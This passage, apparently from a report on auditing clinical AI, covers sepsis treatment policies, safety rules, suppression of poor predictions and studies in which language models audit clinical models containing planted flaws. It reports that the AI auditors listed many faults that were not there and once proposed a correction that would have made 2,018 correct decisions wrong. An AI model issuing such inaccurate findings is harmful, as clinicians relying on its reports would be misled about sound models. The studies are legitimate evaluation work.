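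In another case, a patient deteriorated suddenly but apparently received no treatment until the next step. The doctor attributed this to a wrong time stamp. Moving two fluid treatments one step earlier removed the excess influence.

It is worrying that one blood pressure reading could affect the estimate so much, but a clinician can solve this kind of problem in minutes. The reviewer should not know whether a correction would help or hurt the policy, because it is easy to find reasons to discard an inconvenient record. The method can't detect confounding that slightly affects thousands of records, since removing any one of them would barely change the result.

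### Evaluating only the decisions doctors disagree about

Limiting the situations in which the policy can depart from usual practice can also make the estimate more reliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, looked for situations in which doctors had treated similar patients differently. They reduced 102,844 time points, all from patients with low blood pressure, to 19 "decision regions". In these regions, the policy chooses no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or fluids and vasopressors together. It follows usual practice elsewhere.

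Fewer decisions mean fewer ratios to multiply, so more patients keep a useful weight. The effective sample size was between 705 and 785 for the three policies the researchers tested, compared with 1,000 for current practice. All three policies had better estimated results than current practice.

Nineteen regions are also few enough for clinicians to read through. In two of them, patients had already received high doses of vasopressor, and the policy recommended both fluids and more vasopressor. In one of these regions, patients also needed a lot of oxygen, so their doctors may have held back fluids to protect their lungs. Two of the three policies recommended no treatment for patients with the lowest blood pressure. The researchers suggest that the policies had learned that treatment made little difference to patients who were likely to die anyway, and call for more investigation of these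 cases.

Researchers read the notes of 50 patients to find out why doctors had disagreed with the model's policy. The notes contained general plans, such as reducing the vasopressor "as tolerated", but no reasons for specific actions. Chart review can show what a model missed about a patient, but it often doesn't show why the doctor chose a treatment.

This approach can't evaluate doses or discover treatments that few doctors use. The decision regions may also hide confounding, because doctors may treat apparently similar patients differently for reasons that aren't recorded in the database. Even so, a hospital could realistically run a trial to test the claim that, where doctors disagree, patients who got fluids did better.

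### Models that copy the withdrawal of treatment

A policy close to usual practice is easier to evaluate, but it can copy decisions that make sense only for particular patients. When a dying patient's family and doctors agree on comfort care, the doctors reduce or stop vasopressors. A model trained on these records may learn that very ill patients should get less treatment.

Ren and Liao (2026) call this "toxic mimicry" in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*. They argue that common measures can't detect it, because a model that reproduces the withdrawal correctly predicts what doctors did. They propose the Counterfactual Clinical Audit, which changes a patient's readings and checks whether the recommended treatment changes in the direction sepsis guidelines support.

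In one test, researchers compared MedDT, which bases its recommendations partly on past treatments, with HCT-RL, which includes several safeguards against copying them. They set lactate to 15 levels, from two standard deviations below average to five above, and applied each level throughout the period covered by the models' input. Guidelines recommend increasing treatment when lactate stays high.

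| | Change in treatment as lactate rose | Rank correlation with lactate |
|---|---|---|
| MedDT | Fell about 15%, then partly recovered at extreme levels | −0.67 |
| HCT-RL | Rose about 10% | +1.00 |

Ren and Liao attribute MedDT's result to comfort care, because patients with very high lactate in the training data were often being moved to palliative treatment. An auditor could check this by retraining the model without those patients and seeing whether the fall disappears.

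The audit doesn't require an estimate of survival, so it avoids the problems of importance weights. But HCT-RL's perfect correlation shows only that treatment rose at every step, and a 10% rise could still be far too small. Changing lactate alone can also create implausible patients, with extreme lactate and otherwise normal readings. And a guideline is a questionable standard for a system meant to improve on guidelines. The audit is most convincing when a model does something no clinician would defend, such as recommending less vasopressor because a patient who still wants full treatment has become sicker.

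### What should follow a good estimate

A good retrospective estimate is a reason to do the next study. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes six levels of evidence for a learned policy.

| Rung | What developers need to show |
|---|---|
| Formulation | The states, actions and rewards make clinical sense |
| Identification | The records can support the comparison |
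| Estimation | The policy probably improves outcomes |
| Stress testing | The result survives plausible changes, such as a different reward or hospital |
| Prospective evaluation | The system helps in real clinical work |
| Monitoring | The benefit lasts after installation |

Zhao recommends reporting estimates from at least two families of evaluation methods where feasible, along with the effective sample size, the distance between the policy and the doctors' behaviour, and the share of decisions with too little data behind them. If the methods disagree, developers should report the disagreement as a finding instead of choosing the most favourable estimate. They should also say which rung they have reached.

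After the stress tests, Zhao would move from replay and simulation to records from other hospitals, and then to silent deployment, in which the software runs on current patients' data but staff don't see its advice. Silent deployment can reveal missing data or recommendations that arrive too late. It can't show whether the advice improves survival, because doctors decide without it. Testing for better survival requires doctors to use the advice, first on a limited basis and then in a controlled trial.

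Experiments with written cases can help before doctors use a model's advice on patients. The sepsis model that Sivaraman and colleagues tested did well on past records but badly in their written cases.

Few learned policies have been tested prospectively. Zhao's review, which covers applications through 2025 but isn't exhaustive, describes the field as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". It found that prospective evaluations were too few and too varied in their outcomes to combine. Randomised studies are more common for phone apps that encourage exercise or taking medication, where an unhelpful message does little harm. These studies often measure an immediate response, such as activity after a message, so they may not show a lasting health benefit.

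The AI Clinician's real-time evaluation, with 64 planned participants, is far too small to measure an effect on deaths. About 22.5% of patients in the developers' data died. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 8,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20% at the usual significance level. It would also have to compare doctors who see the advice with doctors who don't, because doctors won't always follow it.

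## Testing a model with safety rules and planted flaws

A model can score well on average and still recommend a dose that no doctor would defend. If clinicians can describe a dangerous decision exactly, a program can count how often the model makes it. An auditor can look for faults that nobody described in advance by giving the model invented patient cases and checking for strange answers. Nobody knows every fault in a real model, so researchers test auditors by planting a known flaw in a model and checking whether the auditors find it.

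### Four rules for sepsis

The AI Clinician originally had no built-in protection against recommending obviously dangerous doses. In *Rewards and reprimands* (University of York, 2022), two Imperial College London researchers compare such a recommendation to a self-driving car reversing into a wall.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, turned four of these dangers into rules that a program can check. The rules cover giving a patient too little or too much of each treatment. They use mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, and central venous pressure, which doctors measure in the large veins near the heart as a rough guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

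| Hazard | Patient's condition (pressures in mmHg) | Treatment that breaks the rule | Times the condition arose | Clinicians broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low blood pressure | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 ml/h or less | 29,089 | 54% |
| Too much vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 118,869 | 2.5% |
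| Too little fluid | Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Too much fluid | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid already retained | Fluid above 240 ml/h | 9,409 | 37% |

The researchers applied the rules to 984,269 decision points in records from the Boston hospital. Clinicians broke a rule at 21,489 of them (2.2%), and the AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079, about 7% fewer. It did significantly better than clinicians on every rule except the one about too little fluid.

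Those figures cover only situations that arose under doctors' care. If staff had followed the AI Clinician from the start, patients might have developed dangerously low or high blood pressure more often or less often, and the records can't show which.

### Penalising violations in training

Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for every recorded decision that broke a rule. If survival still scored +100 and death −100, the penalty is equivalent to a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. The new policy should therefore choose a rule-breaking dose only when it appears to raise the patient's chance of survival by more than that.

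The retrained system broke a rule in 18,929 decisions, 12% fewer than clinicians but only 6% fewer than the original AI Clinician. One possible reason so many violations remained is that the AI Clinician gives everyone in a patient group the same advice. If only a few patients in a group have very low blood pressure, the dose that looks best for the whole group may break the rule for those few.

A separate program could compare each recommendation with the patient's readings and block any that broke a safety rule. This would help catch unsafe recommendations that physicians miss. In the Imperial College simulation, physicians would have failed to stop about one in six.

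Fewer violations don't necessarily mean better treatment. The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which the researchers think was a response to the penalty for leaving low blood pressure untreated. But any dose above zero avoids that penalty, even one too small to help the patient.

The researchers also conclude that the penalties barely affected performance, because the policy's estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, still far above the clinicians' value of 0. These values are hard to believe because, on the original reward scale, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, and 0 would mean that half of the clinicians' patients died, more than twice the real death rate.

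*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) found that policies trained without a penalty for breaking safety rules can break them much more often than clinicians do. The rules came from sepsis guidelines and covered errors such as giving high-dose vasopressors before enough fluid. Clinicians broke them in 7.9% of decisions, while two unpenalised policies broke them in 18.2% and 13.1%. Adding a penalty, with a target of at most 10%, lowered the policies' rates to 7.8% and 5.3%. Their estimated values fell by less than 3%, though these estimates also came from past records.

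The two studies used different rules and models, so they don't conflict. But a hospital can't assume that a new sepsis policy will follow safety rules just because the AI Clinician did slightly better than doctors on four of them.

### Hazards nobody listed, and good exceptions

The AI Clinician's recommendation for the bypass patient breaks none of the four rules. It gives her 848 ml of fluid over four hours, or 212 ml/h, just under the limit of 240 ml/h. Its vasopressor dose of 0.13 is far below the limit of 0.65. Yet the fluid would probably have raised her risk of pulmonary oedema.

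Festor and colleagues list several other hazards that a finished system should cover, including giving large volumes of fluid to patients with heart failure or pulmonary oedema. A rule about oedema might have flagged the bypass patient's dose. But the signs of fluid in her lungs were in the radiologists' notes, which the AI Clinician doesn't read, so the program checking the rule would need access to those notes.

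Safety rules can also wrongly class good decisions as unsafe. After some brain haemorrhages, arteries in the brain go into spasm, and doctors may deliberately use vasopressors to raise blood pressure above normal. A program that blocked high doses whenever blood pressure was high would prevent this treatment. Leaving low blood pressure untreated may also be right for a dying patient who has chosen comfort care. The researchers tried to exclude such patients from the data but expect that some remained.

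According to the University of York, the clinicians who chose the four hazards considered them "unquestionably dangerous". Yet doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. They did this more often when patients had less organ failure and lower lactate, so they may have tolerated a low reading in someone who otherwise looked well. Other violations were probably mistakes, such as leaving a very sick patient on a high vasopressor dose after their blood pressure had recovered.

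These exceptions make the comparison with doctors less fair. A doctor's decision counts as unsafe even when there was a good reason to break the rule, and the AI Clinician gets credit for recommending something else. Clinicians would have to read a sample of the charts to find out how many violations were justified.

### Withholding advice that is likely to be wrong

Software can also hide a prediction when it is probably wrong or very uncertain. A second model, trained to detect where the first performs poorly, filters the predictions the doctor sees. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and the Boston hospital. One task was to predict at triage which patients would die or need intensive care. The other was to predict at discharge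 which would return within 30 days.

The researchers used clinicians' real decisions but simulated how they would respond to the predictions. The simulated clinicians changed their minds only if the model predicted a worse outcome than they had expected. In those cases, they always changed their minds about patients who were elderly, took many drugs, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and did so 20% of the time for other patients. The researchers tried three ways of choosing which predictions to hide, two based on likely errors and one on uncertainty. The table gives the AUC for each arrangement.

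| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Clinicians shown every prediction | Clinicians with some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Hiding predictions prevented most of the harm from following the model at discharge, where clinicians were more accurate, but lost much of the model's benefit at triage, where the model was more accurate. Hiding some predictions beat every other arrangement only for discharge in Nashville, where it beat clinicians alone by less than 0.01. A hospital that knows its clinicians outperform a model could get nearly the same result by not using the model.

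Hiding predictions can also affect some groups of patients more than others. Brown and colleagues compared white patients with all others, patients under 50 with older ones, and men with everyone else. For each pair of groups, they calculated:

gap = ½ × |difference in true positive rates| + ½ × |difference in false positive rates|

The true positive rate is the share of patients with a bad outcome whom the clinician or model flagged. The false positive rate is the share of patients without a bad outcome whom the clinician or model flagged. Suppose the true positive rates are 80% for white patients and 70% for others, and the false positive rates are 10% and 16%. The gap is the average of the two differences, 10 and 6 percentage points, which is 8 points.

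When the model was more accurate than clinicians, hiding some of its predictions left fairness gaps no larger than when clinicians decided alone, and sometimes smaller. When clinicians were more accurate, their own decisions were either fairer than at least one of the hiding methods or not significantly different. With a realistic model, hiding some predictions was often fairer than showing them all. Hiding predictions based on uncertainty was the fairest method in four of eight comparisons.

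The gap doesn't measure how many predictions each group receives. If a model works poorly for one group, the second model might, for example, hide 40% of that group's predictions and only 10% of everyone else's. Hiding unreliable predictions may be safer than showing them, but that group then gets much less from the software. The researchers raise this concern and say it did not arise in their experiments. A hospital should still count how many predictions the software hides in each group.

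Real clinicians may also react to a missing prediction in ways the simulation didn't include. Some might take it as a sign that the patient is safe. Others might trust the predictions they do see more than they should, because they assume the software has removed the bad ones.

For sepsis dosing, nobody can label past recommendations as right or wrong, so a second model has no errors to learn from. Developers could instead withhold any recommendation that is based on very few cases. If they required at least 50 past patients, the doctor would never have seen the dose recommended for the bypass patient, because only six patients in her group had received it. Under such a rule, patients unlike most of those in the records would get advice less often.

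### Comparing errors between patient groups

Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues (2020) introduced *FairLens*, an early method for finding groups that a model serves badly. They imagined a hospital checking a commercial black box on the hospital's own records before buying it. They used Doctor AI, a neural network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit, as a stand-in for the product.

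The hospital would first compare the product's overall accuracy with the manufacturer's figure. In this audit, the model's ten most likely diagnoses included 48% of the actual diagnoses in the Boston records, compared with 64% in its original published test.

FairLens then divides patients by age, sex, ethnicity and insurance, which produced 432 overlapping groups. It ranks the groups by how much the predicted mix of diagnoses differs from the real one, and lists the conditions the model predicts too often or too rarely. Finally, it looks for entries in patients' histories that seem to cause the errors.

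The model performed worst for Black men aged 15 to 25 with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It predicted mood disorders far too often for them and schizophrenia too rarely. This could be a serious bias, but the group contained only 16 people.

Small groups often look worst by chance. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer for 20% of patients in every group. In a group of 16, there is about a 2.7% chance that it will be wrong for seven or more patients (an error rate of roughly 44% or higher). Among 100 separate groups of that size, about three would look this bad even though the model's underlying error rate is the same in all of them. An auditor should therefore use a ranking like this to decide where to collect more records.

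The explanation for the errors also needed checking, because one of the three entries most associated with the false predictions of mood disorders was a record of giving birth, which makes little sense for a group of men.

### Auditing a model with queries alone

FairLens needs patient records with the real diagnoses. An auditor who has neither the records nor the model's code can still test the model on invented patients and study its outputs. This is often the only option with a commercial product.

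The simplest test is to change one input and keep the rest the same. If predicted risk falls as a patient becomes drowsier, the model may have reversed a risk factor. A large jump in predicted risk between the ages of 68 and 69 would be implausible. The AI Clinician's design makes similar jumps in its recommended doses likely, because a small change in one reading can move a patient into another group with a completely different dose.

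Invented patients can also show how a model handles emergencies that are rare in the records. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, created test patients under doctors' guidance, including some whose condition worsened over time. The models they tested, which predicted deaths in hospital, missed 66% of the serious problems in these patients. Only about 13% of the patients in one of the original datasets had died, so an ordinary test on held-out records would have included few critical cases.

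An auditor can look for less obvious faults by fitting a *surrogate*, a readable formula that imitates the black box. The auditor sends the model thousands of invented patients and finds the formula that best reproduces its answers. Risk models usually work in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A very short surrogate for the risk of death might be:

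log-odds = −2 + 0.04 × (years over 60) + 0.9 (if drowsy)

For a drowsy 80-year-old, the score is −2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = −0.3, a risk of about 43%. Suppose the black box gives the same score for men but −1.3, or about 21%, for women. If the same difference appears for drowsy women of other ages, the auditor has found a subgroup whose predicted risk may be too low.

A good overall fit can hide such a subgroup. Auditors usually report R², the share of the variation in the black box's answers that the surrogate reproduces. If the variance of those answers is 1.5, failing to reproduce a one-unit error that affects 6% of patients lowers the surrogate's R² by only about 0.04. The auditor therefore has to check the average fit and also search for groups where the surrogate's answers differ from the black box's.

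If the correct behaviour is written down, the auditor can compare every answer with it. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, built small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy planning request can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. A four-rule protocol gives the right answer. In some of the training data, every request that broke a rule about the jaw also broke a rule about the maximum dose. The networks learned to ignore the jaw, and would have passed any test that used similar requests. In the pilot study, the networks caught none of the requests that broke only the jaw rule.

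Comparing 21 networks against the protocol on about 400,000 invented requests took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, had only 150 queries per network. It found the ignored rules and a shifted dose threshold in the networks it tested, but it found a hidden trigger in only one of three. The trigger affected requests with a missing structure and a tumour region between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, about 1% of the possible range of volumes, so a few queries can easily miss it.

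Nobody can write a complete protocol for sepsis doses, which is why Festor and colleagues had to settle for four clear dangers.

### Planting flaws in 32 stroke models

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports the most thorough test of auditing by queries. The test used models trained on data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Liu and Yang trained logistic regression models, neural networks and two kinds of model built from decision trees on 25 facts recorded when each patient joined, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. One model of each kind predicted death within six months and another predicted death or dependency at six months, which gave eight clean models.

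The researchers then made three flawed copies of each clean model, so there were 24 flawed models and 32 in all. They planted each flaw by adding an error to the model's log-odds.

| Planted flaw | Example | GPT-6 Astra's successful runs | Models in which the script found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for a subgroup | Log-odds 1.0 too low for women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
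| Reversed risk factor | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk of death | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible jump | Log-odds rise by 1.0 if the patient joined the trial more than 24 hours after the stroke | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| **Total** | | **69 of 72** | **24 of 24** |

An error of −1.0 in log-odds lowers a 40% risk to about 20%. To reverse a factor, the researchers subtracted twice its effect, so a factor that had raised the log-odds by 0.8 now lowered them by 0.8.

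GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each model three times without knowing which ones had flaws. It could write and run calculations, including queries to the model, but could not see the model's code. The instructions didn't mention planted flaws but did ask for the same three kinds of problem. A typical audit took 16 minutes. The researchers fixed the scoring rules before the audits began and later checked every calculation for attempts to look inside the model. They found none in the audits that used queries alone.

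GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 96% of runs (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). The interval is based on 24 results, one per model, because the three runs on each model always agreed. All three failures were on one model, in which the researchers had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are). That factor's original effect on log-odds was 0.29, the smallest of the eight they reversed.

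The surrogates that GPT-6 Astra wrote were also accurate, with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler formula that a human analyst might fit. But GPT-6 Astra's formulas were typically 128 terms long, compared with 42 for the simpler formula. A program can check a formula with 128 terms, but it is too long for a doctor to read on a ward round.

The script that found all 24 flaws also used only queries, but its designers knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. This gave it a considerable advantage over GPT-6 Astra, which had to supply its own medical knowledge and choose its own tests. A hospital worried about a specific fault should probably write a script, which will be cheaper and more predictable. A language model could be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, but this experiment didn't test that, because the instructions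 named the kinds of problem.

GPT-6 Astra did not need access to the models' internal weights. For the two clean neural networks, its surrogates scored an R² of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also found this in an experiment with simulated patients. The flaw in that experiment came from training data that under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. GPT-6 Astra found the affected group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. A vendor could therefore allow a useful audit without revealing its model's weights.

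These models predicted risk and had errors large enough to matter. An auditor could query a sepsis policy in the same way, but would have fewer established facts to check its doses against.

### Why a clinician must check each report

In the stroke experiment, GPT-6 Astra also reported many things that weren't planted flaws. Across all the audits that used only queries, it listed 1,132 problems, 1,089 of which a program could check against the model.

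| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 (40%) |
| Present in the model, but below the minimum size | 412 (38%) |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 (7%) |
| Not found in the model | 164 (15%) |

To pass, a reported jump or subgroup error had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds, enough to raise a 20% risk to about 24%. A report about a reversed risk factor passed if the factor lowered risk on average. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of reports to fail, but 655 (60%) did. They divided the failures into the last three rows of the table after seeing the results, so those categories are less reliable than the overall failure rate.

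Nearly all the reports of problems below the minimum size concerned small jumps in the tree-based models. These models divide patients at cut-off points, so their predictions move in steps. The typical step was 0.15, which would turn a 20% risk into about 22%. The jumps GPT-6 Astra reported were real, but few clinicians would care about them. The 164 reports of problems that the program could not find are more worrying, though some may have been true for the particular invented patient that GPT-6 Astra tested.

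The length of the list didn't show whether a model was faulty. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 17.3 problems for clean models and 10.0 for flawed ones. When it found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first, but it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. The first item in those 21 lists passed the check only six times, and 11 times the program couldn't find it in the model. A reader who trusted the first item would often have blamed a clean model for a fault it didn't have.

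Nusrat and Nusrat also found it harder to confirm that a model was healthy than to identify a broken one. When Claude Opus 5.5 had only the networks' weights to work from, it recognized two of five healthy networks as healthy without being prompted to stop and answer. For another healthy network, it reported a nonexistent fault and proposed a correction that would have made 2,018 correct decisions wrong.

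A program can query the model again, without patient records, to confirm that predicted risk jumps at 24 hours and measure the size of the jump. A clinician then has to judge whether the jump is a mistake, considering whether treatment changes at that point, whether patients who arrive late differ in some other way, and whether the difference would affect anyone's care. The program also could not check 43 reports about the direction of a risk factor's effect, because those factors were not on the list of established ones.

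### A faithful description is not knowledge about patients

A report can describe a model accurately and still be false about patients, because models learn chance patterns along with real ones. Liu and Yang also asked GPT-6 Astra to list relationships in the models that a doctor would not expect. It listed 601 across the eight clean models, such as two factors that together raise risk more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers tested each one on the 7,578 patients who had joined the trial later and had a known outcome at six months. The models had never used these patients' records. They counted a relationship as confirmed if it had the predicted direction and was statistically significant after adjustment for all the other inputs.

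| Source of the relationships | Held in later patients | Held in later patients, among those that first passed the same test on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Ordinary statistical search of the training data | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs of factors | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

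Almost nine in ten of the relationships GPT-6 Astra proposed did not hold. The statistical search looks better in the middle column partly because it kept only its strongest candidates. In the fairer comparison on the right, the two did about equally well, and most of GPT-6 Astra's successes were relationships the search had also found. GPT-6 Astra's estimates of how likely each relationship was to hold were only a weak guide to which ones did.

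Comparing several models doesn't reliably remove chance patterns. Liu and Yang simulated the patients in their earlier experiment, so they knew every true relationship. They trained three networks on different random samples of these patients. All three learned that certain laboratory values lowered risk in combination, an effect the researchers had not built into the data. An auditor who saw the same pattern in all three networks might easily have thought it was real.

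Even a relationship that holds in later patients may not be a reason to change treatment. The pneumonia model linked asthma to lower risk, and that link would probably have held in new records for as long as hospitals kept sending asthmatic patients to intensive care.

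## Checking a model's recommendations while it is in use

A model can pass its tests and still become inaccurate after a hospital starts using it. If hospitals had trusted the pneumonia model and stopped sending asthmatic patients to intensive care, more of them would probably have died, and the link the model had learned between asthma and survival would have disappeared. A hospital can notice such a change only if it records what the model recommended, what staff did and what happened to the patients.

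### What to record

The table shows what a hospital would need to keep for each recommendation, with an invented sepsis example.

| What to record | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the model received them | Arterial pressure 58 mmHg at 14:00; no new lactate, so the software used the 06:00 value | Find wrong or outdated data |
| Model version and settings | Version 2.1, installed on March 3 | Link a change in results to an update |
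| Recommendation | 500 ml of fluid over four hours, plus norepinephrine | Compare the advice with the treatment |
| What the clinician saw, and when | Opened the recommendation at 14:06 but not the explanation | Tell rejected advice from unread advice |
| What the clinician did | Gave 250 ml of fluid and no norepinephrine | Measure partial acceptance |
| Reason for any difference | Ultrasound suggested fluid in the lungs | Sort the overrides |
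| Outcome | Arterial pressure 66 mmHg at 18:00; alive after 90 days | Check the model's predictions |

The hospital has to save the model's inputs at the time of each recommendation because charts change later. A laboratory may correct a result, or a nurse may enter a blood pressure an hour late. An auditor who reruns the model on the finished chart may get a different recommendation from the one the doctor saw.

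Staff also need to record their reasons when they make a decision. Doctors in the INHALE trial later overestimated how often they had followed the algorithm, and the patient notes that Zhang and colleagues read contained no reasons for specific actions. But doctors who have to explain every override will soon click the first option on the list, whatever their real reason. A hospital could instead ask for a short written reason when a decision differs greatly from the recommendation, and for a random sample of the rest.

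Systems that use language models need a longer record. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose a log of the doctor's question, the sources the system retrieved and each step towards its answer, with times and user names. The log would also record every change to the system's library of guidelines, so an auditor could see which edition the system had used. The design would make tampering evident, but nobody has built it yet, and the researchers expect problems with privacy and speed.

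### Sorting the overrides

When a clinician overrides a recommendation, the model may have been wrong or lacked information, or the clinician may have made a mistake. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes errors that come from the input data, the user and the algorithm. A hospital can often prevent bad inputs and misuse, but usually only the developer can change the algorithm.

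A reviewer with a saved record can often tell these causes apart by rerunning the same version of the model. Suppose the software recommends ciprofloxacin for a urinary infection, but the doctor prescribes nitrofurantoin and gives the reason as "previous resistant infection, treated elsewhere". The reviewer asks the other hospital for the old result and, if there is one, adds it to the inputs. If the recommendation changes to nitrofurantoin, the model had lacked information. If it is still ciprofloxacin, the model may be ignoring old results, which would be a model error. If the other hospital has no such result because the doctor confused two patients, the reason for the override was a clinician error, even if nitrofurantoin worked.

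Rerunning the model doesn't help if it has no input for the missing fact, such as an ultrasound finding. An override can also have several causes. A doctor might have rejected the AI Clinician's dose for the bypass patient because of the fluid in her lungs, which the model had no information about. But the dose was also based on a group of only six patients. The reviewer should record both problems, because correcting one would not correct the other.

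For the remaining cases, clinicians can compare the two plans without knowing which came from the software or what happened to the patient. If they know the patient died, they may mistake a reasonable decision for an error. Specialists will still disagree about some sepsis doses, and the hospital should leave those overrides unclassified.

Reviewers also need to sample the recommendations that clinicians accepted. Some physicians in the Imperial College simulation accepted unsafe recommendations, and an audit of overrides alone would miss every such case.

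### Drift

Drift is a change in a model's performance caused by changes in patients, treatments or methods of recording data since the model was trained. For example, a hospital may start to admit older patients, buy a new laboratory analyser or adopt a different definition of sepsis.

Alerts can become less useful when a condition becomes less common. Suppose a model flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. If 60 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the model correctly flags 36 and wrongly flags 94, so 28% of the flagged patients have it. If only 30 have sepsis, the model correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 97, and the share falls to 16%. The model still distinguishes the two groups as well as before, but staff now get more than five false alarms for each correct one.

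A hospital can detect some changes in the inputs, such as a sudden rise in missing lactate results, within a day. Detecting a loss of accuracy takes longer because the hospital has to wait for outcomes and allow for chance. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance below which staff immediately stop using the system.

A rule for suspending a model needs to draw on enough patients that chance alone rarely triggers it. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk for 100 patients each month, and the hospital will suspend it after any month with 27 or more events. Chance alone would produce that many events in about 6% of months, so the hospital would have about an even chance of suspending a sound model within a year. Checking three months of data at a time would make false alarms rarer but could leave a faulty model in use for longer.

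### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

An accurate prediction can also look wrong if it leads doctors to treat the patient. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and correctly gives each a 40% risk of septic shock without extra treatment, so 40 of them would develop it. Doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk, and only 20 do. An auditor who compares the 40% prediction with the 20% outcome may wrongly conclude that the model's estimates are all twice as high as they should be.

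Correcting this apparent error could be dangerous. If the hospital halved every prediction but still alerted doctors only to risks above 30%, similar patients would no longer trigger an alert. Without the extra treatment, 40 in every 100 would develop septic shock.

Treatment also makes the model appear worse at ranking patients. Suppose another 100 patients have a 20% risk, trigger no alert and get no extra treatment. Both groups now have 20 events. Treatment has therefore lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

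Treatment can also hide a bad model. If a model predicts a 20% risk for patients whose untreated risk is 40%, and doctors give them all a treatment that halves their risk, 20% will have the event and the model will look perfectly calibrated.

An alert can help create the outcome that confirms it. Researchers often identify sepsis in records by looking for organ dysfunction together with orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so a patient who would not otherwise have met the definition counts as a correct prediction.

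Antibiotic models that predict existing resistance largely avoid this problem. If staff take a urine sample before treatment, the laboratory result doesn't depend on which drug the doctor then chooses. Forecasts of emergent resistance are more affected, because if doctors stop giving ciprofloxacin to patients with a high forecast risk, the hospital will have few outcomes to check those forecasts against.

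### Silent periods and comparison sites

A hospital can find out what would happen without the alerts by hiding some of them at random while the software still records them. Suppose the model flags 500 patients at 40% risk, and the software hides the alert for 100 of them. With the same treatment effect as before, about 40 of those 100 patients would have the event, compared with about 80 of the other 400 (20%). The 40% rate in the hidden group shows that the model is calibrated, and the 20-point difference between the groups measures the benefit of the alerts. With only 100 hidden alerts, chance could move the 40% figure by about ten points in either direction.

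In this example, hiding the alerts also leads to about 20 extra cases of septic shock. That would be hard to justify once a hospital knows the alerts help. The best time for a silent test is before launch or after a major update, when the benefit is still uncertain.

Hospitals could also turn alerts on and off in randomly chosen weeks, which is simpler to organise. But during the silent weeks doctors may still apply what they learned from the alerts, so the test could underestimate the benefit. The INSPIRE trials avoided this by randomising whole hospitals.

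A comparison hospital runs the model without showing doctors its alerts while another hospital uses it. This avoids withdrawing alerts from doctors who rely on them, but the two hospitals' patients may differ. If a group of hospitals plans to install a model in stages, it can choose the order at random and use the hospitals still waiting as the comparison.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Outside researchers have shown how much a hospital can miss if it relies on a developer's figures. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American maker of health record software, released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed it and, because it was proprietary, depended on Epic's account of its accuracy.

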